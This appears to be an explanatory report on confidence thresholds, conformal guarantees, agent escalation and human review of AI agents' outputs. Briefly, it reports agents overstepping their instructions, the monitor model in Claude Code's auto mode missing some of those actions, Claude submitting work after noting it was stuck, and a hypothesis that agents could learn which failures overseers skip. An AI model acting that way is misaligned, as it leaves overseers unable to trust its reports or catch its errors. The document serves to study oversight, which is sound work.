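Training a model to follow any target it is given has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training and stated it in each prompt. The hallucination rate still stayed almost the same at every target. Models trained for one fixed penalty have done better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which such models beat an external threshold when penalties were high.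 One fixed penalty may be enough for a firm with a single use in mind.

### Four sources of a confidence score

An external threshold needs a score for each output.

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The agent rates its confidence, say from 0 to 100 | Ratings are often too high |
| Token probabilities | A program reads the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it wrote | They depend on wording and length, and many providers hide them |
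| Agreement across samples | The model answers several times, and a program or a second model counts how often each claim recurs | It costs several runs and misses consistent mistakes |
| A separate trained scorer | Another program learns from labelled cases which outputs tend to be wrong | It needs labelled cases and may fail on new kinds of case |

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but Lin and colleagues found that it is a weak guide to whether the agent will succeed. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than an estimate based only on how many steps the agent had taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

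Token probabilities measure uncertainty about words, which can differ from uncertainty about facts. A model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both give the same answer. Further training can also distort the probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Comparing several answers by meaning avoids problems caused by differences in wording. This takes little compute for a single fact, but repeating a 50-step run ten times takes a lot, and it is harder to decide whether two actions are equivalent than whether two sentences are. A trained scorer can use signs from the whole run, such as failed searches or contradictory results.

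*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three easily confused operations: learning an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold. Calibration usually doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so it doesn't help a firm choose which ones to send to a person.

Calibration matters when the threshold has to match real costs. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model estimates its chance of success as it works and hands over to a stronger model when that is worth the cost. In simulations, the benefit depended on how well calibrated the estimates were.

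### Moving the threshold

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and gives each a confidence score. Coverage is the share of outputs that pass without human review. The table shows what happens in this invented case as the firm raises the confidence threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of passed outputs that are wrong | Right outputs sent to a person |
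|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 80 | 85% | 35 | 4.1% | 85 |
| 90 | 75% | 20 | 2.7% | 170 |
| 95 | 60% | 10 | 1.7% | 310 |
| 99 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 504 |

Each increase in the threshold catches fewer errors per added review. With a threshold of 80, people review 150 outputs, 65 of which are wrong, or one error for every 2.3 reviews. Raising the threshold from 95 to 99 adds 200 reviews and catches six more errors, or one for every 33 added reviews.

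A confidence threshold is different from an accuracy threshold, which is the share of outputs that must be right in the long run. In the table, 95.9 percent of the outputs that pass a confidence threshold of 80 are right, because most of them score well above 80. A firm that set its confidence threshold at 95 to get 95 percent accuracy would send 250 more outputs to people than it needs to.

This depends on how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, 10 percent of the passed outputs would be wrong at any threshold, so passing 750 outputs would let through about 75 errors instead of 20.

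The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after every check. At a threshold of 90, it would be 2 percent if people corrected every wrong output they received, and it rises with each one they miss.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

A firm could read its threshold off such a table, but the table describes past cases, and the next 1,000 may turn out worse. Conformal methods choose the cut-off in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee about new cases. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used one to remove doubtful claims from GPT-4's answers:

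1. **Collect a calibration set.** They took questions typical of the intended use, had GPT-4 answer them and split each answer into separate claims, and marked every claim as acceptable or not by hand.
2. **Score the claims.** GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each question, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that contained it.
3. **Find the cut-off each answer needs.** This is the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the false claim about a strike appears in two of five fresh drafts, and no false claim appears in more, the answer needs a cut-off just above 2.
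4. **Choose one cut-off for all.** With 99 calibration answers and a 90 percent target, they would sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
5. **Filter new answers.** The system removes every claim that scores below the cut-off and writes the answer from the rest.

The guarantee comes from ranking the answers by the cut-off each one needs. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore at least a 90 percent chance that it needs a cut-off no higher than the 90th, in which case no false claim remains. In general, with n calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the method uses the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 95 percent target requires at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99 percent target at least 99.

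The argument holds however poor the score is, but a poor score makes the answers less useful. On short biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised the share to about 80 percent and kept about half the claims. On mathematics problems, removing roughly 10 percent of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. In one biography, GPT-4 had listed four people called John Estes, and the filter removed all but the blues musician. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a system could meet any target by removing every claim.

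### From claims to actions

Newer work applies the idea to whole answers and actions. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a model reasons through a problem several times and answers only if enough of the attempts agree. This limits how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *CORA* (2026) similarly lets the user set a limit on harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone.

To apply such a limit to the 1,000 invented outputs, suppose the firm wants at most 2.5 percent of all cases to end in a wrong output that nobody reviews. As a safety margin, the standard rule adds one imaginary case and counts it as an error. At a threshold of 80, this gives 36 errors in 1,001 cases, or 3.6 percent, which is too many. At 90, it gives 21 in 1,001, or 2.1 percent, so the firm can use that threshold.

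The 2.5 percent conformal limit covers all cases, including those that go to a person. Among only the outputs that pass at a threshold of 90, 2.7 percent are wrong. A firm that promised its clients 97.5 percent accuracy in unreviewed reports would therefore break its promise even though the conformal limit held.

### When the guarantee fails

Conformal guarantees hold on average, so a particular system can fall short, for example because of an unlucky calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves, one for calibration and one for testing, the share of correct answers varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. More calibration data should reduce that variation.

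An agent can also meet an average accuracy target while being much less accurate on some cases. If 90 percent of the companies are large and the agent is right about 98 percent of them, it can be right about only 68 percent of the small ones and still meet a 95 percent target overall. The guarantee would then be of little use to an investor in small companies.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. If the firm calibrates on manufacturers and then assesses banks, or replaces the model, the guarantee no longer holds. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore claims no conformal guarantee, although it tunes its thresholds on held-out cases in much the same way.

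The assumption fails within a single agent run because each step depends on the earlier ones, as Lin and colleagues note. Guaranteeing each step separately also gives only a weak guarantee for the whole run. If each of 20 steps has at most a 1 percent chance of an undetected error, we can conclude only that the run has at most a 20 percent chance of containing one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that pass difficult questions from one model to the next.

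A firm can avoid this problem by treating each complete run as one case and calibrating on the final results. The guarantee then holds if the tasks are exchangeable, but the firm gets the score only after the run ends, when the agent may already have taken a harmful action.

Sometimes no useful cut-off exists. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) identifies conditions under which no procedure for setting one can certify a model's outputs, so the system has to abstain.

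### Do agents ask when they should?

An external threshold can be used to choose which outputs to escalate, but it can't supply a question the agent never thought to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they need information only a person has. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop had to be.

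The agents could question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied a missing fact only if they asked specifically about that fact. The table gives the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
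| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On programming tasks, the agents resolved 24 to 36 percent of the gaps and solved fewer than 10 percent of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents guess confidently in programming because so much of it follows common practice.

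The drop in solved tasks makes some agents seem to ask less often than they do. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. If Claude independently had a 61 percent chance of resolving each gap, it would fill all the gaps in an average task in about 15 percent of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts for about 40 percent of tasks. That is close to its actual result, so missing two gaps in five is enough to explain the drop. The two GPT models left more than three quarters of the gaps unresolved, which is a more basic problem.

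Agents find most gaps in their information by working on the task. When Claude could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. A pipeline that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the useful ones. An agent may also notice a problem and not ask about it. In 45 percent of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

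Training can improve how an agent asks questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with programming. They tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

### The same odds, different decisions

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied a simpler decision, in which the agent knows roughly how likely it is to be right. Eight models made predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

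All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how often they escalated at a given accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half at 91 percent. Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate more than half its cases at any accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how readily it escalated, so a firm that changes models may also change its escalation policy without knowing it.

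The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as asking a person, so an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The table shows how often each model's choices matched this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
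| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped most when the model could also reason about them. The results with more reasoning are less certain because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

Further training on worked examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of right choices to almost 100 percent, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But the examples taught it to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of asking. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its share of right choices fell to about 84 percent. Outside such an experiment, the accuracy figure has to come from one of the imperfect confidence scores.

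## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A person who reviews an agent's output is another verifier, and a firm can measure how many errors that person catches. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches and corrects 60 percent of those, 2 percent of all outputs are still wrong. With an error rate e and a catch rate c,

residual error rate = e × (1 − c).

Any right outputs that the reviewer spoils come on top of that.

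When a pipeline sends its doubtful cases to people, its final error rate depends heavily on how many errors they catch. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 outputs, a confidence threshold of 90 let 20 wrong outputs pass and sent another 80 wrong ones to reviewers. If reviewers caught all 80, the final error rate would be 2 percent. If they caught only 60 percent of them, they would miss 32, and the rate would be 5.2 percent.

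### Approval, supervision and later review

Suppose the agent from the filings example emails its reports to clients. An analyst could approve each report before the agent sends it, watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, or read a sample of the sent reports every month. Approval can prevent any error she notices, but every report has to wait for her. Watching the agent doesn't hold up the work, but she has to spot the problem in time. A client may act on a sent report before she reviews it, but she can still correct it and learn how often the agent makes errors.

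*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels for three human oversight roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Supervision relies on vigilance, which tends to decline over time.

Companies rely heavily on human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems. In that study, 68 percent of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

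### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

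In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

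Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly flawed advice is worse than no advice.

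A reviewer can also make good output worse. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three later randomised trials with physicians, none of which showed that a physician with a language model did better than the model alone. A person who is less accurate than the agent will correct some of its errors but may also overrule it when it is right.

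Physicians may defer to AI less in ordinary practice than in trials with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a program could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong one.

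### Missing an error with confidence

Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

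Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had done some checking, but it was too general to expose the fault. A firm would therefore learn little about which approvals to distrust by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Time spent was a better sign of whether people caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. When they caught it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

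A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These samples are very small, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure.

### Rare errors and less watchful reviewers

In these experiments, about a quarter to half of the cases contained a hidden error. A good agent makes errors far less often, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

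Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

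A majority vote of seven students missed an even larger share of the rare cells than a single student did. If each student has a 48.9 percent chance of catching a cell, a majority vote of three catches it 48.4 percent of the time, and larger groups do worse. The panels of models that judged maths answers had the same problem. Taking a closer look whenever any one reviewer objects would catch more errors but would also raise more false alarms.

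The students were looking at cells, not an agent's reports, so the exact rates won't carry over. But if the same tendency applies, reviewers will check a more accurate agent less closely, which will cancel some of the gain in accuracy. The table uses invented catch rates to show how this could happen.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
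| 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

A firm that halves its agent's error rate can still pass more errors to clients if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 60 percent, 40 reach clients. If the agent makes 50 errors and reviewers catch only 10 percent, 45 do. Once the error rate has fallen by more than a factor of 2.5, fewer errors reach clients than before even if reviewers catch none, because the agent now makes fewer than 40.

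### Approving almost everything

The best data on everyday approvals comes from coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97 percent.

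If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Other data point more clearly to fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (direct instructions to the computer).

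To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The catch rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

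In auto mode, a separate model rather than the user reviews each risky action. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product, and the result depends on who was reviewing. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not harm their own projects. In an earlier test, the model missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that the switch was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tests also covered dangerous commands, which people can sometimes recognise on sight, while a wrong revenue figure looks no different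 from a correct one.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and they can check whether a cited case exists with a search. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers still submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for failing as gatekeepers, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

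The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represented themselves. Many of these people may not have known how to check a citation.

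The number of cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total very high. If he is right about the cause, the decline is weak evidence that people have become more careful.

The count can't be turned into a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. But it does show that people with a duty to check don't always do so. Courts have responded by making the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Whether an authority exists has a definite answer, so a program could check this in every filing, which would leave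 people more time to check that the authorities are cited accurately.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such failures are more than individual lapses. They say that companies design agents in ways that make good oversight nearly impossible, and that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires.

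They argue that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal of their own while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and interrupts with requests for approval. Under that load, people fall back on shortcuts and take fluent prose, a citation or a passed test as a sign that the work is right.

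Reviewers may also lose skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues see this happening with AI. They cite an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI, and software developers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review.

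Finally, they describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries and weaken review further. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The experiments on dangerous commands and silent defects support the first. On skill, Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners caught 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, so reviewers who lost skill would miss more defects. The study found no difference in defects caught between participants who often delegated work to agents and the others, but with 36 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present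 no measurements of it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas with an agent the user must decide whether to let it act in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that tired people don't read them closely and that explanations can be wrong. A third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that much of this training relies on human preferences, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less critical.

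Anthropic's results suggest a harder objection, that a program should do most of the approving. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, but the model in auto mode was also better than the testers at judging whether a command was dangerous. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether the model would be better than rested, expert reviewers who see only a few important requests, which is the comparison that matters for Mitchell and colleagues' argument.

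### Showing the evidence

Other researchers have tested some of the many ways to improve oversight that Mitchell and colleagues list, such as showing reviewers the evidence for each claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

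The sources helped physicians when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. In 48 cases, the physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder.

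Citations therefore help only if someone checks them, and deep-research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from an AI don't reliably make up for a lack of checking, since they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. For the filings report, this favours showing the analyst the exact line of the filing that gives revenue of $480 million rather than a paragraph explaining the agent's figure, because the analyst can compare the line with that figure in seconds.

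A warning can also direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians in which ChatGPT's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is quick to read, but it will be least reliable where the other models share ChatGPT's mistakes.

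### Planting errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by slipping known errors into their work, and doing so can also raise the rate. Epping and colleagues tested the idea with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. One in five of the real images showed a cancerous cell. The real images were mixed with test images that had known answers, and after each test image users learned whether they had been right.

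Individual users missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the real images when the test images had the same share of cancerous cells. When half the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The method takes extra time because a third of all the images were tests.

The researchers also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no, then corrected for their tendency to guess too low. With nine judgements per image, this reduced the share of missed cells from 28 percent with yes-or-no answers to about 9 percent, and kept false alarms at around 3 percent. Few firms could afford nine reviewers per report, but they could still ask one for a probability.

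Feedback may have helped the programmers too. After three tasks, they saw how well their code had worked, and their catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Some of the improvement could have come from practice with the tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test error should take a break, change tasks or get more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate staff.

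### Judging before looking

Physicians who wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's, which should have made them harder to mislead, scored no higher than those who saw the AI's at the start. This result comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), one of the three trials that *AI Consilium* summarises. Those who judged first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat physicians without AI, who scored 75 percent. Judging first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, and 723 seconds among physicians who followed the instructions exactly.

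So the extra minute or so brought no measurable benefit. But the AI in this trial was highly accurate on its own, so physicians had little to gain from questioning it. The trial also didn't include planted errors, which an independent first judgement should help people catch. The physicians' answers may also have influenced the AI. It was told to analyse the case independently first, but it didn't always seem to do so in the transcripts.

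### Reviewing less, more carefully

Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to approve single actions, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that people engage when a question is rare and important enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer then sees all the related changes together. But an early error can spread through the whole unit before anyone looks at it.

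Sending only the riskiest outputs to people also makes errors more common among the outputs they review. In the invented case, 10 percent of all outputs were wrong, but 32 percent of the 250 that fell below a confidence threshold of 90 were. If the prevalence effect holds here, reviewers will catch a larger share of the errors they see. Raising the threshold to 99 would send 600 outputs to review, of which only 16 percent are wrong, so the extra reviews might also make the others less effective.

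The amount of human review needed to reach a reliability target depends on how well the system can identify its own errors. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Fewer reviews also leave more time for each. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would take about 97 hours at 5.8 minutes each, the time programmers spent when they missed a defect. Reviewing only the 250 doubtful outputs would take 45 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the time they spent when they caught one. The 20 wrong outputs that scored above the threshold would still get no review.

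## Where does a threshold such as 95 percent come from, and how should one be set?

Whether 20 unreviewed errors in 1,000 outputs are too many depends on how much harm the errors do and how much work it would take to find them. Organisations often adopt a round number, such as 95 percent, without weighing the two.

### Three meanings of 95 percent

The phrase "95 percent" can refer to a requirement for a whole system, a rule for a single output or a property of a statistical method.

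| Use | Example from the filings agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | At least 95 in 100 reports must be right in the long run | Which reports are wrong |
| Confidence threshold | A report passes without review only if it scores at least 95 | What share of the passed reports are right |
| Confidence level | The method for estimating accuracy gives a range that contains the true value in 95 percent of samples | Whether the accuracy is high enough |

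Suppose the firm checks a random sample of 200 reports and finds that 190 are right. The measured accuracy is 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 97 percent, so the true accuracy could well be below a threshold of 95 percent. The confidence level is separate from the accuracy. If only 120 of the 200 reports were right, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 67 percent.

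The 95 percent confidence level is a convention. The statistician Ronald Fisher helped establish it in 1925, when he called a 1-in-20 chance a convenient limit for judging whether a result was significant. It doesn't follow that a system wrong one time in 20 is good enough.

### A custom in medical coding

Medical coders translate patients' records into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which insurers and health services use to calculate payments. Their work resembles that of an agent extracting facts from documents, and auditors set accuracy thresholds for medical coding long before language models existed.

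The 95 percent figure does not come from a single standard. AAPC, a US association of medical coders, reports that the industry has no published accuracy standard. Pass rates for coding doctors' visits are generally 80 percent in a first audit and 90 percent or more in established compliance programmes. AHIMA, an association for health information managers, has suggested 95 percent for diagnosis codes, but not every organisation has adopted it. In Radiology Today, an audit director calls 95 percent "pretty stringent and difficult to accomplish".

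Some employers use the figure to decide how closely to watch a coder's work. At TTUHSC El Paso, a university health centre in Texas, coders who repeatedly miss 95 percent face counselling and corrective action. A score of 80 to 89 percent leads to training and a new audit in 90 days, while a score below 80 leads to a new audit in 30 days. After three consecutive scores below 80, the centre holds back claims until someone has reviewed all of them.

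The 95 percent threshold also appears in US federal law, without a published derivation. The Affordable Care Act moves money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones, so auditors check the diagnoses that the payments depend on. In a 2013 white paper, the US health department, HHS, suggested that reviewers in these audits agree at least 95 percent of the time, calling this "one threshold we are considering". It also asked whether harder judgements should have a different threshold. The resulting rule, HHS (2014), requires 95 percent for all review outcomes, with 85 percent allowed for the first two years. A J. J. Keller copy of the rule, stored ten years later, still contains the 95 percent requirement.

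HHS did not explain in the white paper why it chose 95 percent over 90 or 98. The figure also measures agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong code. For the same audits, HHS considered using a 95 percent confidence interval to compare auditors' results, which is an unrelated use of the number.

The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) applies a 5 percent limit to financial error. According to OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ*, most of its compliance agreements with healthcare providers require a review of 50 randomly chosen items. If the net financial error reaches 5 percent, the provider needs a larger audit. Below that level, the provider needs no further audit that year but must still refund any overpayments, as OIG's *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures* explains. The limit therefore determines when a larger audit is needed and doesn't make a 5 percent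 error acceptable. OIG also warns against relying solely on a "rule of thumb" percentage to decide whether a problem is material.

Britain's health service sets different accuracy thresholds for different codes. Under NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023), an acute hospital trust meets the standard if 90 percent of its primary diagnoses are coded correctly and exceeds it at 95 percent. The figures for secondary diagnoses are 80 and 90 percent, and those for mental health trusts are 5 or 10 points lower. The standard doesn't explain any of these numbers. Digital Health and Care Wales recommends minimums of 90 and 80 percent, and notes that they match the English requirements and that the coders' qualifying exam also requires 90 percent. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, but their origin is still unexplained.

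The same work can also get different scores, depending on what the auditor counts. ICD10monitor's *Intrigued by Coding Accuracy?* describes a method that divides the coder's correct codes by the number of codes the reviewer assigned. If the reviewer assigned ten codes and the coder got nine of them right but added two that didn't belong, the score is 90 percent. If the reviewer deducts the two extra codes, the score drops to 70 percent, and with enough extra codes it can be negative.

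### Targets for finding documents

Lawyers and medical researchers who use software to search large document collections often set a target for recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and a program selects 1,000 documents, including 95 of the relevant ones. Its recall is 95 percent, but only 9.5 percent of the documents it selected are relevant, and it classified 90.9 percent of all documents correctly.

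Systematic reviews try to gather every study on a medical question. Researchers who test software for this work commonly measure how much reading it saves at 95 percent recall. Cochrane, a leading publisher of such reviews, set a target of 99 percent for a program that recognises reports of randomised trials. A missed trial could change a review's conclusion, which is a good reason for a high target but doesn't explain the choice between 95 and 99 percent.

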